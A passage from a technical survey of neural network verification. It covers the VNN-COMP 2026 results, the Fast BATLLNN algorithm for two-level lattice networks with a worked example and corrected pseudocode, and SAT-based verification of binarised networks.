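Copying values is also a problem. The formula min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b) uses a twice, but a plain layered network can't carry the value of a past a ReLU layer directly, so it has to compute max(0, a) − max(0, −a). If a can have either sign, this adds two undecided units just to copy a number. The verifier loses some precision because it relaxes each of these units separately.

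These difficulties come from the way the network is written as much as from the function it computes. For example, a tool called Relusplitter takes a network and a requirement and produces an equivalent network with more undecided units, which makes the same requirement harder to prove. VNN-COMP 2026 used 104 networks from such a collection, some original and some rewritten. A verifier that treats minima and maxima as such can work with the linear functions directly and avoid the problem. General tools can still do well on such networks when there are only two inputs to split.

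### How the method extends beyond ReLU networks

For each operation, the backward pass needs only a rule that gives a line above and a line below it on a known range, so it doesn't depend on layers or ReLU units. auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α,β-CROWN, applies this to arbitrary computation graphs, in which each node is one operation and the edges show where its inputs come from. It has rules for convolutions, pooling, the attention layers of transformers, sigmoid and tanh units, and trigonometric functions, and any operation with a rule can appear anywhere in the graph.

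Splitting is harder to generalise because a sigmoid or a sine has no "on" and "off" states to split into. GenBaB, another component of α,β-CROWN, instead splits the range of the function's input. For example, when z is between −1 and 1, the best parallel lines around z² are 0 and 1, which leave a gap of 1. Halving the range to between 0 and 1 cuts the gap to ¼, with the lines z − ¼ and z. However, splitting never makes a square exactly linear, as it does a ReLU, so the verifier may keep splitting forever if a requirement holds with no margin.

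Supporting a wide range of operations lets users build parts of the requirement into the network. In the ml4acopf benchmark, a network outputs settings for a power grid, and extra nodes calculate how badly those settings break the laws of power flow. The calculation uses squares, sines and cosines, which the older VNN-LIB format could not express and a verifier for ReLU networks cannot handle.

The third ingredient is batching. The subproblems in branch and bound all use the same network with different bounds, so a GPU can process thousands of them together in the same matrix operations. The results may not be sound, however. PyRAT's developers promise correct handling of floating-point rounding only on the CPU, and α,β-CROWN runs in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. A user who needs a proof that accounts for rounding errors may have to use a slower baseline.

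### "General" is a matter of degree

The table shows the nine highest scores in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, which had 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. The last column counts wrong verdicts and "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
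| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Several of these tools are not fully general. Bright, from the University of Kent, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units. It entered 11 benchmarks and averaged about 91 points on them, well above PyRAT's average of 76 over all 24. Part of that gap comes from Bright's choice of benchmarks, but for a user with an ordinary ReLU network, its average is a better guide than its seventh-place ranking. The tool in eleventh place, nnenum, also targets ReLU networks. It represents the possible values in each layer as star sets, which are polytopes written in a form that makes it easy to apply linear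 layers to them. Its developers have only recently added some support for connections that skip layers.

NNV accepts many more architectures, but its team adjusts the method to each benchmark. Every run starts with a search for counterexamples among a fixed number of samples. If that finds nothing, the tool tries a rough overestimate of the outputs, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where that is feasible. The team may start further along this sequence, depending on the size of the network and its inputs. For the largest problems, NNV also offers a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A "holds" verdict from this method is not a proof, so it should not count in a comparison with a sound specialised tool. The same applies to SobolBox, whose developer says its "holds" verdicts are unsound because they rest on sampled outputs.

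Competition results generally show what tools can do when their developers configure them. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in 2025 the teams fixed their settings before the final test sets became public. So they could tune for a family of problems but not for individual instances. NeuralSAT is an exception because its team uses the same settings everywhere. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning as an aim for future competitions.

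In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight verifiers on local robustness problems with their default settings, as an ordinary user might, because most of these tools have dozens of settings and tuning them takes expertise. A speedup comparison can be fair with either default or tuned settings, as long as both tools get the same treatment. If the author of a specialised tool has tuned it by hand, the general tool should be tuned too.

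General verifiers have become easier to get running. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates an interface, available since release R2026a, that lets MATLAB users call α,β-CROWN, the competition winner.

### Why one baseline is not enough

König and colleagues tested whether any verifier dominates the others. They collected 79 image classifiers from the literature, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network they checked local robustness at 100 images, with δ = 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each run had a one-hour limit. The whole study used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

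No verifier came first everywhere. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives these counts for the three GPU tools on ReLU networks without max pooling, out of 2,500 problems per dataset:

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| Solved by at least one | 2,308 | 2,364 |

BaDNB ranked last by a wide margin on one dataset and first by a wide margin on the other. The study also measured each tool's marginal contribution, the number of problems only that tool solved. β-CROWN's marginal contribution on MNIST was zero, even though it solved the most problems overall.

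The CPU tools complemented each other as well. On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved 915 problems and VeriNet 841. Running each for half an hour solved 963, using the same total computing time as running one for an hour. On MNIST, the best pair solved 1,817 problems, compared with 1,799 for the better of the two alone.

These gains from combining tools are modest, since the best single GPU tool already solved 97% to 99% of what all three could solve together. Choosing the wrong tool mattered much more. Someone who used β-CROWN for the CIFAR-10 networks would have missed about 500 problems that BaDNB solved. If a specialised verifier is tested against only one general tool, part of its advantage may therefore come from the choice of that tool. Comparing it with two or three baselines that use different methods would reduce this risk.

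Some of the differences came from implementation limits rather than algorithms. Most of the MNIST problems that Neurify failed to solve used networks with three-dimensional input arrays, while Neurify was written for two or four dimensions. Support for other architectures was also thin. Only one CPU tool could read the 400 MNIST problems on networks with max pooling, and it solved five of them. The tool versions in the study date from around 2022, so the rankings are out of date, and α,β-CROWN in particular has improved a lot. The order probably still changes from one set of networks to the next, as it did in the study, and checking it on one's own networks takes little effort.

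### A general verifier written in two months

The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, did not exist a year earlier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines nearly all the techniques described above, including bound propagation, optimised slopes, star sets and mixed integer programming. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers think may be new. Vibecheck reached 97% of the winner's score in the regular track, also came second in the extended track, and gave no wrong verdicts.

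The same group also maintains nnenum, whose main papers date from 2020 and 2021. It scored 489 points in the regular track, less than a quarter of vibecheck's total. The comparison is a little unfair because nnenum runs on the CPU and supports only ReLU networks, but covering more architectures and moving to a GPU used to take a research group years.

Still, a newcomer should expect to need more than two months. Bak knows the field unusually well, and VNN-COMP lists him as one of its two general chairs. The main algorithms and thousands of test problems from earlier competitions were also already public. Having these problems suits a coding agent because it can try a change and immediately see whether the results improve.

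With those reservations, the episode suggests that coding agents make it easier both to write a specialised verifier and to improve a general one. A specialised verifier has fewer operations to support, so someone who understands the mathematics should now be able to write one in weeks or less. That makes it reasonable to build one for a single project, which was rarely worth the effort before. But if a general tool is slow only because it lacks a rule for one operation or splits the wrong variables, a user with a coding agent may be able to fix it rather than write a new tool. Researchers who publish a speedup also have less excuse for comparing against an old or badly configured baseline.

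Checking a verifier's verdicts has not become easier to the same extent. A bug that makes a verifier report "holds" too often also makes it look fast, and the competition usually detects such an error only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two of its benchmarks address this problem. The designer of SAT ReLU knows every correct verdict in advance, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal. Until tools provide them, the developer of a specialised verifier can compare its verdicts with those of general tools on small networks. This comparison may not be possible on the large networks that justify building a specialised verifier, because the general tools may not finish.

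## Checking output ranges of two-level lattice networks

General-purpose verifiers perform poorly on TLL networks because every minimum and maximum becomes a group of ReLU units. Fast BATLLNN works directly with the local linear functions and selector sets, which it takes from the network's weights, instead of analysing those units. Ferlez and colleagues restricted it to TLL networks and box properties, and report that it ran 400 to 1,900 times faster than three general-purpose verifiers. The tool checks upper and lower limits by different methods, and only the method for upper limits stays fast as the number of inputs grows.

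### A TLL network as a formula

A TLL network with one output computes

f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x) )

Here ℓ₁ to ℓ_N are the local linear functions (constant terms included) and s₁ to s_M are the selector sets. Each selector set lists the functions that enter one of the M minima, and a function can belong to several sets. A TLL network with several outputs consists of one such network per output, all of the same size, so a tool can check each output's limits separately.

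A small example has one input x between 0 and 3, with

ℓ₁(x) = x, ℓ₂(x) = 2 − x, ℓ₃(x) = x − 2

s₁ = {1, 2}, s₂ = {3}

so that f(x) = max( min(x, 2 − x), x − 2 ). The output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and reaches 1 again at x = 3. Its true range is [0, 1].

Tarela and Martínez proved in 1999 that every continuous piecewise linear function has a formula of this kind. *AReN* (Ferlez, 2019) turned the theorem into a network architecture for controllers. Because f is continuous, it can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal, which is also the only place their order can change. The order of all N values at a point x therefore determines which of them f equals. The formula never needs more minima than there are different orders in the input set. The example has three orders, because ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ cross at x = 1 and ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ cross at x = 2,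 but two minima are enough.

As a neural network, the formula needs one layer that computes all N linear functions. The remaining layers have fixed weights and carry out two-way comparisons such as

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

each of which takes four ReLU units. The largest two-input networks that Ferlez and colleagues used, with N = M = 64, have 16,384 units. The 64 linear functions take only 192 numbers to write down, and together with the selector sets they determine the output completely. An ordinary deep network also switches between linear functions, but its weights don't list them.

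### Upper limits

Suppose the requirement is f(x) ≤ b for every x in the input set P. A maximum exceeds b exactly when at least one of its terms does, and a minimum exceeds b exactly when all of its terms do. So the requirement is violated exactly when, for some j,

a single x in P satisfies ℓᵢ(x) > b for every i in sⱼ.

For a fixed j these are linear inequalities in x, as are the constraints that define P. Deciding whether they have a common solution is a linear feasibility problem, which a linear programming solver can handle. The verifier solves at most M of them and stops at the first violation. In the example:

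| b | s₁: x ≥ b and 2 − x ≥ b | s₂: x − 2 ≥ b | Verdict on f ≤ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | x ≥ 1.2 and x ≤ 0.8, so no solution | x ≥ 3.2, outside P | Holds |
| 0.8 | 0.8 ≤ x ≤ 1.2 | Not needed | Violated, for instance at x = 1 |

The table has ≥ where the condition has >, because solvers work with non-strict inequalities. The difference matters when b equals the true maximum. For b = 1, the inequalities for s₁ have the solution x = 1 and those for s₂ have x = 3, but f is exactly 1 at both points, so the requirement holds. Fast BATLLNN therefore searches each feasible problem for an interior point, where the inequalities hold strictly. This takes up to N more linear programs. In exact arithmetic, the check then gives the right answer even when b equals the true maximum, whereas splitting the input range with interval bounds would never finish in that case.

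The interior test, as Ferlez and colleagues state it, can report a false violation for controllers that saturate. Suppose a steering controller computes min(u(x), 30), which caps its output at 30 degrees, and the requirement is an upper limit of exactly 30. Wherever u(x) is above 30, both non-strict inequalities hold, and those inputs can form a set with an interior. The test would then count them as a violation, although the output never exceeds 30. Whether the program makes this mistake depends on how it searches for interior points.

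A different linear program avoids this problem. For each j, it finds the largest t for which some x in P satisfies ℓᵢ(x) ≥ t for every i in sⱼ. This t is the highest value that the minimum over sⱼ reaches on P, and the largest of the M results is the exact maximum of f. In the example, both selector sets give t = 1. So M linear programs are enough to find the upper end of the output range, and the user doesn't need to choose a threshold first.

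### Lower limits

For the requirement f(x) ≥ a, the quantifiers swap. A maximum is below a when all of its terms are, and a minimum is below a when at least one of its terms is. The requirement is violated exactly when

there is an x in P at which every selector set contains some i with ℓᵢ(x) < a.

This is no longer a list of M linear problems, because any member of a set may be the one below a. A verifier could pick one member from each set, test whether those functions can all be below a at the same input, and repeat this for every possible choice. The number of choices is the product of the set sizes, which is 2 × 1 = 2 in the example. But 64 sets of two members give 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, and 64 sets of 32 members give about 10⁹⁶.

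Nearly all of this work is unnecessary because every choice draws from the same N inequalities. For each i, the equation ℓᵢ(x) = a defines a hyperplane, which is a point if there is one input and a line if there are two. The N hyperplanes divide the input space into regions, and within each region every local linear function is either entirely below a or entirely above it. To test a region, the verifier lists the functions that are below a there and checks whether every selector set contains at least one of them. If so, f is below a on the whole region; otherwise, f is above a there.

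For a = −0.1, the hyperplanes inside P are the points x = 1.9 and x = 2.1:

| Region | Functions below −0.1 | In s₁ = {1, 2}? | In s₂ = {3}? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.9 | ℓ₃ | No | Yes |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | None | No | No |
| 2.1 to 3 | ℓ₂ | Yes | No |

No region has "yes" for both sets, so the requirement holds. For a = 0.1 there is another boundary, at x = 0.1:

| Region | Functions below 0.1 | In s₁ = {1, 2}? | In s₂ = {3}? |
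|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | ℓ₁, ℓ₃ | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | ℓ₃ | No | Yes |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | ℓ₂, ℓ₃ | Yes | Yes |
| 2.1 to 3 | ℓ₂ | Yes | No |

The requirement is violated near x = 0 and near x = 2, and a verifier that starts from the left can stop after one region.

This check needs no interior-point step. If f is below a at some input, then by continuity it is also below a at nearby inputs, so the violation covers part of at least one full-dimensional region, provided P itself is not flat.

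Together the four checks place the minimum of f between −0.1 and 0.1 and the maximum between 0.8 and 1.2. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) finds output ranges this way, by binary search on the threshold. Narrowing an interval from width 2 to 0.01 takes eight checks. The steepest local linear function limits how fast the output can change, which gives the search a starting interval.

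### Searching the regions

Each region corresponds to a pattern of N entries, one "above" or "below" for each function. There are 2^N possible patterns, and most of them describe no input. The verifier has to find the patterns that describe some input without trying all 2^N.

Fast BATLLNN starts from one region and finds its neighbours. Crossing one hyperplane changes one entry of the pattern, so the tool changes each entry in turn and uses a linear program to test whether any input fits the new pattern. It then repeats this from each neighbour, solving on the order of N linear programs per region. The tool also adds the boundaries of P to the list of hyperplanes and ignores any region outside them.

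Standard methods for this search, known as reverse search, save memory by recomputing the route back to the start instead of storing it. Ferlez and colleagues organised the search by levels so that many processor cores could work at once. A region's level is the number of hyperplanes between it and the starting region. The cores divide up the regions on one level, find all their neighbours on the next, and enter them in a shared table that removes duplicates. The search never returns to a completed level, so the tool can delete that level's table.

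The search produces regions one at a time and can test each as it appears. It may therefore find a violation after only a few regions, but it must test every region to prove that the requirement holds.

### Errors in the printed pseudocode

The two public versions of the paper describe the region test differently, and the pseudocode in both is wrong. The example is small enough to show this by hand.

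The pseudocode in the 2021 preprint by Ferlez and colleagues checks only the first function below a that it finds in each region. It reports a violation if every selector set contains that function, and otherwise skips the region. It therefore cannot detect a violation in a region where no single function below a belongs to every selector set. In the example, no function belongs to both sets, so the pseudocode returns "holds" for every limit. The accompanying text gives yet another condition, requiring only that each function below a belong to some selector set, which is true of any function the network uses.

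The text of the 2022 conference version correctly requires every selector set to contain at least one function below a. But the pseudocode does the opposite, reporting a violation as soon as it finds a selector set with no such function. In effect, the loop tests whether f is below a everywhere and returns "holds" if it is.

| Rule | a = −0.1 | a = 0.1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict on f ≥ a | Holds | Violated | Violated |
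| 2021 pseudocode | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 2022 pseudocode | Violated | Violated | Holds |

A correct version takes four steps:

1. Take the next region that overlaps P and list the functions below a there.
2. If some selector set contains none of them, return to step 1.
3. If every selector set contains at least one, report "violated" and stop.
4. When no regions are left, report "holds".

The pseudocode for upper limits has a smaller error. When the solver returns a point, the pseudocode tests whether all N functions exceed b there, although only those in sⱼ matter. This normally adds running time without changing the result, because the interior-point search follows anyway.

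A programmer or coding agent who copies either printed version to check lower limits will produce an unsound verifier, though these errors don't show that the released program is wrong. A lower limit far above the network's largest output is a good test case, since a correct verifier must report it as violated. In the example, both printed versions return "holds".

### Where the halved exponent comes from

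The maximum number of regions that N hyperplanes create in n dimensions is the same as for a hidden layer of N units with n inputs. When N is much larger than n, it grows like Nⁿ/n!. Let L be the time for one linear program with about N constraints in n variables. Ferlez and colleagues then give these worst-case bounds, for a fixed number of inputs:

- Upper limit: proportional to M · N · L
- Lower limit: proportional to M · Nⁿ⁺³ · L / n!

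The number of inputs affects an upper-limit check only through the size of the linear programs.

The earlier algorithm, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, handles half-space properties, so it has to bound a weighted sum of outputs. To do this, it must determine which local linear function each output equals, which depends on the order of the functions at each input. That order changes on the hyperplanes ℓᵢ(x) = ℓₖ(x), one for every pair of functions, so a single output has N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes. The number of regions grows with the n-th power of the number of hyperplanes, which gives roughly N²ⁿ. Checking a box property only requires comparing each function with one fixed number, which takes N hyperplanes.

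For N = 64, the limits on the number of regions are:

| Inputs | Lower-limit check (64 hyperplanes) | Earlier algorithm (2,016 hyperplanes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 43,745 | 1.4 billion |
| 5 | 8.3 million | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 15 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10³⁷ |

The true number of regions for the earlier algorithm is slightly lower because its hyperplanes are not independent (ℓ₁ = ℓ₃ wherever ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ and ℓ₂ = ℓ₃). But each of its linear programs can have about 2,000 constraints instead of 64, so the running times can differ by a larger factor than the region counts.

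Measured times agree with this, at least for two inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* tested networks with N = M between 8 and 64 and found that the time to list all regions grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of regions. On the largest networks, a single threshold check took hundreds or thousands of seconds on 24 cores. Ferlez and colleagues later tested Fast BATLLNN on 240 networks from the earlier work, and it averaged less than a tenth of a second per check. The comparison is rough because the input sets and thresholds differed, but a difference this large is hard to explain by the choice of thresholds alone.

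The same earlier paper also covers ordinary networks with one hidden layer. Each unit contributes one hyperplane, so for a network with h units the exponent is about n rather than 2n, even for half-space properties. A user whose network has one hidden layer and few inputs may therefore not need the TLL form. However, such networks cannot represent every piecewise linear function exactly. With two inputs, each unit creates a fold along a whole straight line, whereas the function max(0, x, y) has folds along three half-lines that meet at the origin.

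The number of regions that matter also depends on the threshold, because a hyperplane that misses P does not divide it. In the example, no local linear function falls as low as −3 between 0 and 3, so the limit f ≥ −3 leaves P as one region. A limit well below the true minimum often takes less computation to prove than a tight one.

### Why lower limits are hard with many inputs

The growth with n is not a flaw in the search. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* points out that a TLL network can encode any 3SAT formula, and the lower-limit condition makes this encoding very short. Take the formula from the hardness proof by Sälzer and Lange:

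(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable in the formula. The linear function ½ − x represents the term "X", and x − ½ represents "not X". Each clause becomes a selector set. A term is true exactly when its linear function is negative. The output is negative exactly when every selector set contains a negative function, that is, when every clause contains a true term. So the requirement f ≥ 0 holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

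The input (0, 1, 1, 0), which makes all three clauses true, gives an output of −½. Unlike the encoding for general ReLU networks, this one needs no extra piece to force the inputs to 0 or 1. At x = ½ both "X" and "not X" give zero, so neither counts as true.

A 3SAT formula with n variables needs at most 2n local linear functions and one three-member selector set per clause. A method that computed lower limits in polynomial time for any number of inputs would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

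An upper limit on the same network's output is easy to check. The output can exceed 0 only if all the terms of some clause can be false together, and a verifier can check the clauses one at a time.

Because of this asymmetry, if only the lower limit on a quantity u matters for safety, a designer can train a TLL network to output −u instead. The requirement u ≥ a then becomes −u ≤ −a, an upper limit, which takes M linear programs to check. The designer has to make this change before training, because the negative of an existing TLL network is not in TLL form. The change doesn't help if both limits matter, as they do for most actuators, because one of them will still need the region search.

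### How the tool scaled in experiments

Ferlez and colleagues ran two scaling experiments on randomly generated networks, with every input between −2 and 2. They used 32 processor cores and stopped any check that reached 300 seconds.

In the first, N and M stayed at 64 while the number of inputs went from 1 to 30. No check timed out. The median time increased with the number of inputs, but the shortest and longest times grew very slowly.

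In the second, the number of inputs stayed at 15 while N = M went from 16 to 512. Some checks did time out, and timeouts generally increased with N. The reported medians and quartiles exclude these checks, so they understate the typical time for the larger networks. The networks with N = 512 did not follow the trend, probably because of how the thresholds were chosen. Ferlez and colleagues normally ran each network on random inputs to find a plausible range of thresholds, but at this size their implementation needed too much memory, so they reused the range from N = 256. Those thresholds may have been far from the values the larger network produces, which would make the checks easier.

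The conference version describes one network per size with 20 random thresholds, while the preprint describes 20 networks per size with one threshold each. If the conference version is right, the results for each size depend on the peculiarities of a single network.

The results for many inputs look much better than the worst-case analysis suggests. With 30 inputs and N = 64, there can be up to about 7 × 10¹⁸ regions, which would take about 200 years to list at a billion regions a second. Every check finished in under five minutes, so the tool must have gone through far fewer regions than the maximum.

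### Why random networks may flatter the method

One reason is the choice of requirements. For each network, Ferlez and colleagues computed the output at 10,000 random inputs, doubled the width of the observed range, drew a threshold from the wider range, and chose at random whether it was an upper or a lower limit. If the draw is uniform, half of the thresholds lie inside the observed range and are certain to be violated. Half of the rest are violated by every observed output, such as a lower limit above the observed range. So on average at least three quarters of the requirements are violated, and at most one in eight, or two or three in every 20, is a lower limit that holds. Only these lower limits need a complete search.

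With many inputs, even those few may disappear. Random sampling rarely comes close to the extremes of a function with 30 inputs. Suppose the function is the sum of the inputs, so its true range is −60 to 60. Ten thousand random inputs will typically give sums between about −25 and 25. Doubling the width of that range gives −50 to 50, which is still inside the true range, so every threshold in it is violated. The output of a random TLL network is more complicated than a sum, but the same effect probably makes violations more common as inputs are added.

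The selector sets are also random, and each contains about half of the local linear functions on average. If k functions are below a in some region, the probability that a given selector set contains none of them is roughly 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 10 and 64 sets, the chance that any set contains none of the ten is about 6%. The search will therefore usually find a violation once it reaches a region where ten or so of the 64 functions are below a. This fits the suspicion of Ferlez and colleagues that their generated networks "saturate" and that the search eventually takes a roughly constant number of steps on average, however many inputs the networks have.

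A trained controller differs in both respects. Its selector sets follow from the shape of the function it has learned, and its owner usually expects the requirement to hold. The experiments provide the least evidence about this case, where the lower limit being checked is true and the network has many inputs.

VNN-COMP does not fill the gap. All the networks in its TLL benchmark have two inputs, so a lower-limit check involves at most 2,081 regions. Ladner and colleagues also note that the benchmark's random thresholds tend to produce requirements with counterexamples.

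A user can test the difficult case by finding the lowest output that a search for counterexamples can reach, setting the lower limit slightly below it, and timing the proof. The proof should take seconds at most for a network with two or three inputs. With ten or more, it may not finish, even if the tool checks every upper limit almost instantly.

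## Networks with binary or logic-gate units

A binarised neural network can have many layers, but its weights and the outputs of its hidden units take only the values +1 and −1, whereas a TLL network has a fixed structure and real-valued weights. Engineers developed binarised networks mainly to save time and energy on small devices. These networks also suit SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a solution, because each unit computes a logical function of true/false values.

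### How a unit becomes a counting constraint

A binarised unit multiplies each input by +1 or −1, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. Let +1 mean "true" and −1 mean "false". A unit with weights (+1, −1, +1) and threshold 0 then outputs "true" exactly when

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0

The sum has three terms, "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃", each worth +1 if true and −1 if false. If k of them are true, the sum is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3. The unit outputs +1 when this sum is at least 0, which happens exactly when at least two of the terms are true.

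In general, a unit with n inputs and threshold t needs at least (n + t)/2 true terms, rounded up. A weight of zero removes an input from the count. Many binarised networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each sum by real-valued constants before the comparison. This only changes the required count and, if the scale is negative, turns "at least" into "at most".

Most SAT solvers accept only clauses, each of which joins several terms with "or". Writing a, b and c for the three terms and y for the output, the example takes six:

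(not y or a or b) and (not y or a or c) and (not y or b or c)

(y or not a or not b) and (y or not a or not c) and (y or not b or not c)

Listing combinations like this soon becomes impossible. A unit that needs 50 true terms out of 100 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. The usual remedy, adding variables that keep a running count, reduces the number of clauses to the order of 100 × 50 = 5,000.

Pixels are not binary, so images must first be converted. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, then write a whole number between a and b as a plus the sum of b − a true/false variables. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to δ, they consider a step of 2δ suitable. A pixel then almost always has at most two possible values, so it needs only one variable. With δ = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1,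 this leaves only three grey levels. They found that the choice of step did not noticeably affect test accuracy.

Local robustness also fits this form. The difference between two class scores is again a sum with small whole-number weights, as long as batch normalisation gives all outputs the same scale. When Jia and Rinard imposed this condition on one CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 54.7% without it.

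### How a SAT solver decides the whole network

The solver receives one counting constraint per unit, plus constraints that describe the input set and a violation of the requirement, so any solution is a counterexample.

Consider a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output, all with threshold 0:

- h₁ is true if at least two of x₁, not x₂ and x₃ are true.
- h₂ is true if at least two of x₁, x₂ and not x₃ are true.
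- y is true if at least one of h₁ and h₂ is true.

Suppose the requirement is that y is true whenever x₁ is true. The solver looks for an input with x₁ true and y false:

1. Since y is false, h₁ and h₂ are both false.
2. Since h₁ is false, at most one of its terms is true, and x₁ already is. So x₂ must be true and x₃ false.
3. All three terms of h₂ are now true, so h₂ is true, which contradicts step 1.

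The solver has therefore proved the requirement without trying any cases. To check the stronger requirement that y is always true, it has to try some. It might first set x₁ to true, reach the same contradiction, and record that x₁ must be false. If it then sets x₂ to true, h₂ already has its one permitted true term, so x₃ must be true as well. These values satisfy every constraint, so the input (−1, +1, +1) is a counterexample.

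In larger problems, a recorded rule usually involves several variables. NeuralSAT borrows this technique of recording rules, which often lets SAT solvers avoid checking most of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

Every deduction in the example came from counting the terms already known to be true or false. Jia and Rinard built a solver, MiniSatCS, that stores each unit as one constraint with a running count of these terms, instead of translating the unit into thousands of clauses. They report that this made verification more than a hundred times faster than with the unmodified solver.

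Standard SAT solvers can write out a proof that a formula has no solution, which a separate program can check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the standard proof format does not cover the counting constraints used in the direct method, so nobody can certify a "holds" verdict from MiniSatCS without further tools. A user who needs such a proof can translate the network into clauses instead, but the search will be slower.

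### Why the problem stays NP-complete

With binary values, the number of cases is finite but still large. A 3SAT formula translates almost directly into a binarised network. The clause "X₀ or X₁ or X₂" becomes a unit with weights (+1, +1, +1) and threshold −1, since the sum falls below −1 only if all three variables are false. For m clauses, an output unit with m weights of +1 and threshold m is true only if every clause is true. The output is therefore always −1 exactly when the formula has no solution. Like the TLL encoding, this encoding needs no extra component for the inputs.

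Many deployed networks lie between these extremes, with weights stored as 8-bit integers or 16-bit fractions, for example. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out how hard it is to verify ReLU networks in such formats:

| Network | Linear requirements | Requirements on individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights and exact arithmetic | NP-complete | Not applicable |
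| Weights already in the hardware's number format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, plus a number format to round them to | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that it is larger than NP. An earlier paper had proved PSPACE-hardness for quantised networks, which suggested that rounding makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the richer language for requirements. Their own results show that the language alone is not enough, because the case in the middle row stays NP-complete. The user must also be able to choose the width of the number format, and a ten-digit number can specify a width of billions of bits. Real hardware uses 8, 16 or 32 bits, so the harder case matters little in practice.

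The proofs also show why tools for exact arithmetic do not directly apply to rounded arithmetic. With exact arithmetic, fixing the on/off state of every ReLU unit leaves a linear program. Rounding turns each linear piece into a series of steps, so the linear program no longer describes the network. Alsmann and colleagues instead use the violating input as the certificate, since it has a limited number of bits and anyone can check it by running the network.

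They conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead. Running times can still differ a lot. According to Jia and Rinard, before 2020 verifiers for binarised networks scaled even worse than those for real-valued networks, although both verification problems are NP-complete.

### Exact arithmetic and the arithmetic that runs

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has too few bits to store 16,777,217 exactly. So adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute different outputs for the same network and input.

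Such differences are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for inputs where they matter. Jia and Rinard cite counterexamples constructed for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust.

A computer can add a few hundred values of +1 and −1 in any order without rounding error, because the sums are small whole numbers. The real-valued constants in batch normalisation can still introduce rounding error. But a unit with n inputs has only n + 1 possible sums, so a developer can run the deployed normalisation code on each one and see where the output switches. The verifier's formula then matches the deployed program, as long as pixels are rounded the same way in both.

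VNN-COMP has had to deal with the mismatch between exact and floating-point arithmetic because its organisers check counterexamples by running the network. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues note that two opposite verdicts could then both be correct, one for the original requirement and one for the relaxed version.

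In 2026, a counterexample had to lie exactly inside the input set. If its output broke the requirement only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported it still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for reporting "holds". Opposite verdicts can therefore both score in such cases. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because verdicts very close to the limit depend on how a particular program runs the network.

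### Training networks that a solver can handle

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Narodytska and colleagues used the running-count method to translate binarised networks into SAT formulas. Jia and Rinard made this approach much faster in 2020, and their changes to training mattered at least as much as their solver.

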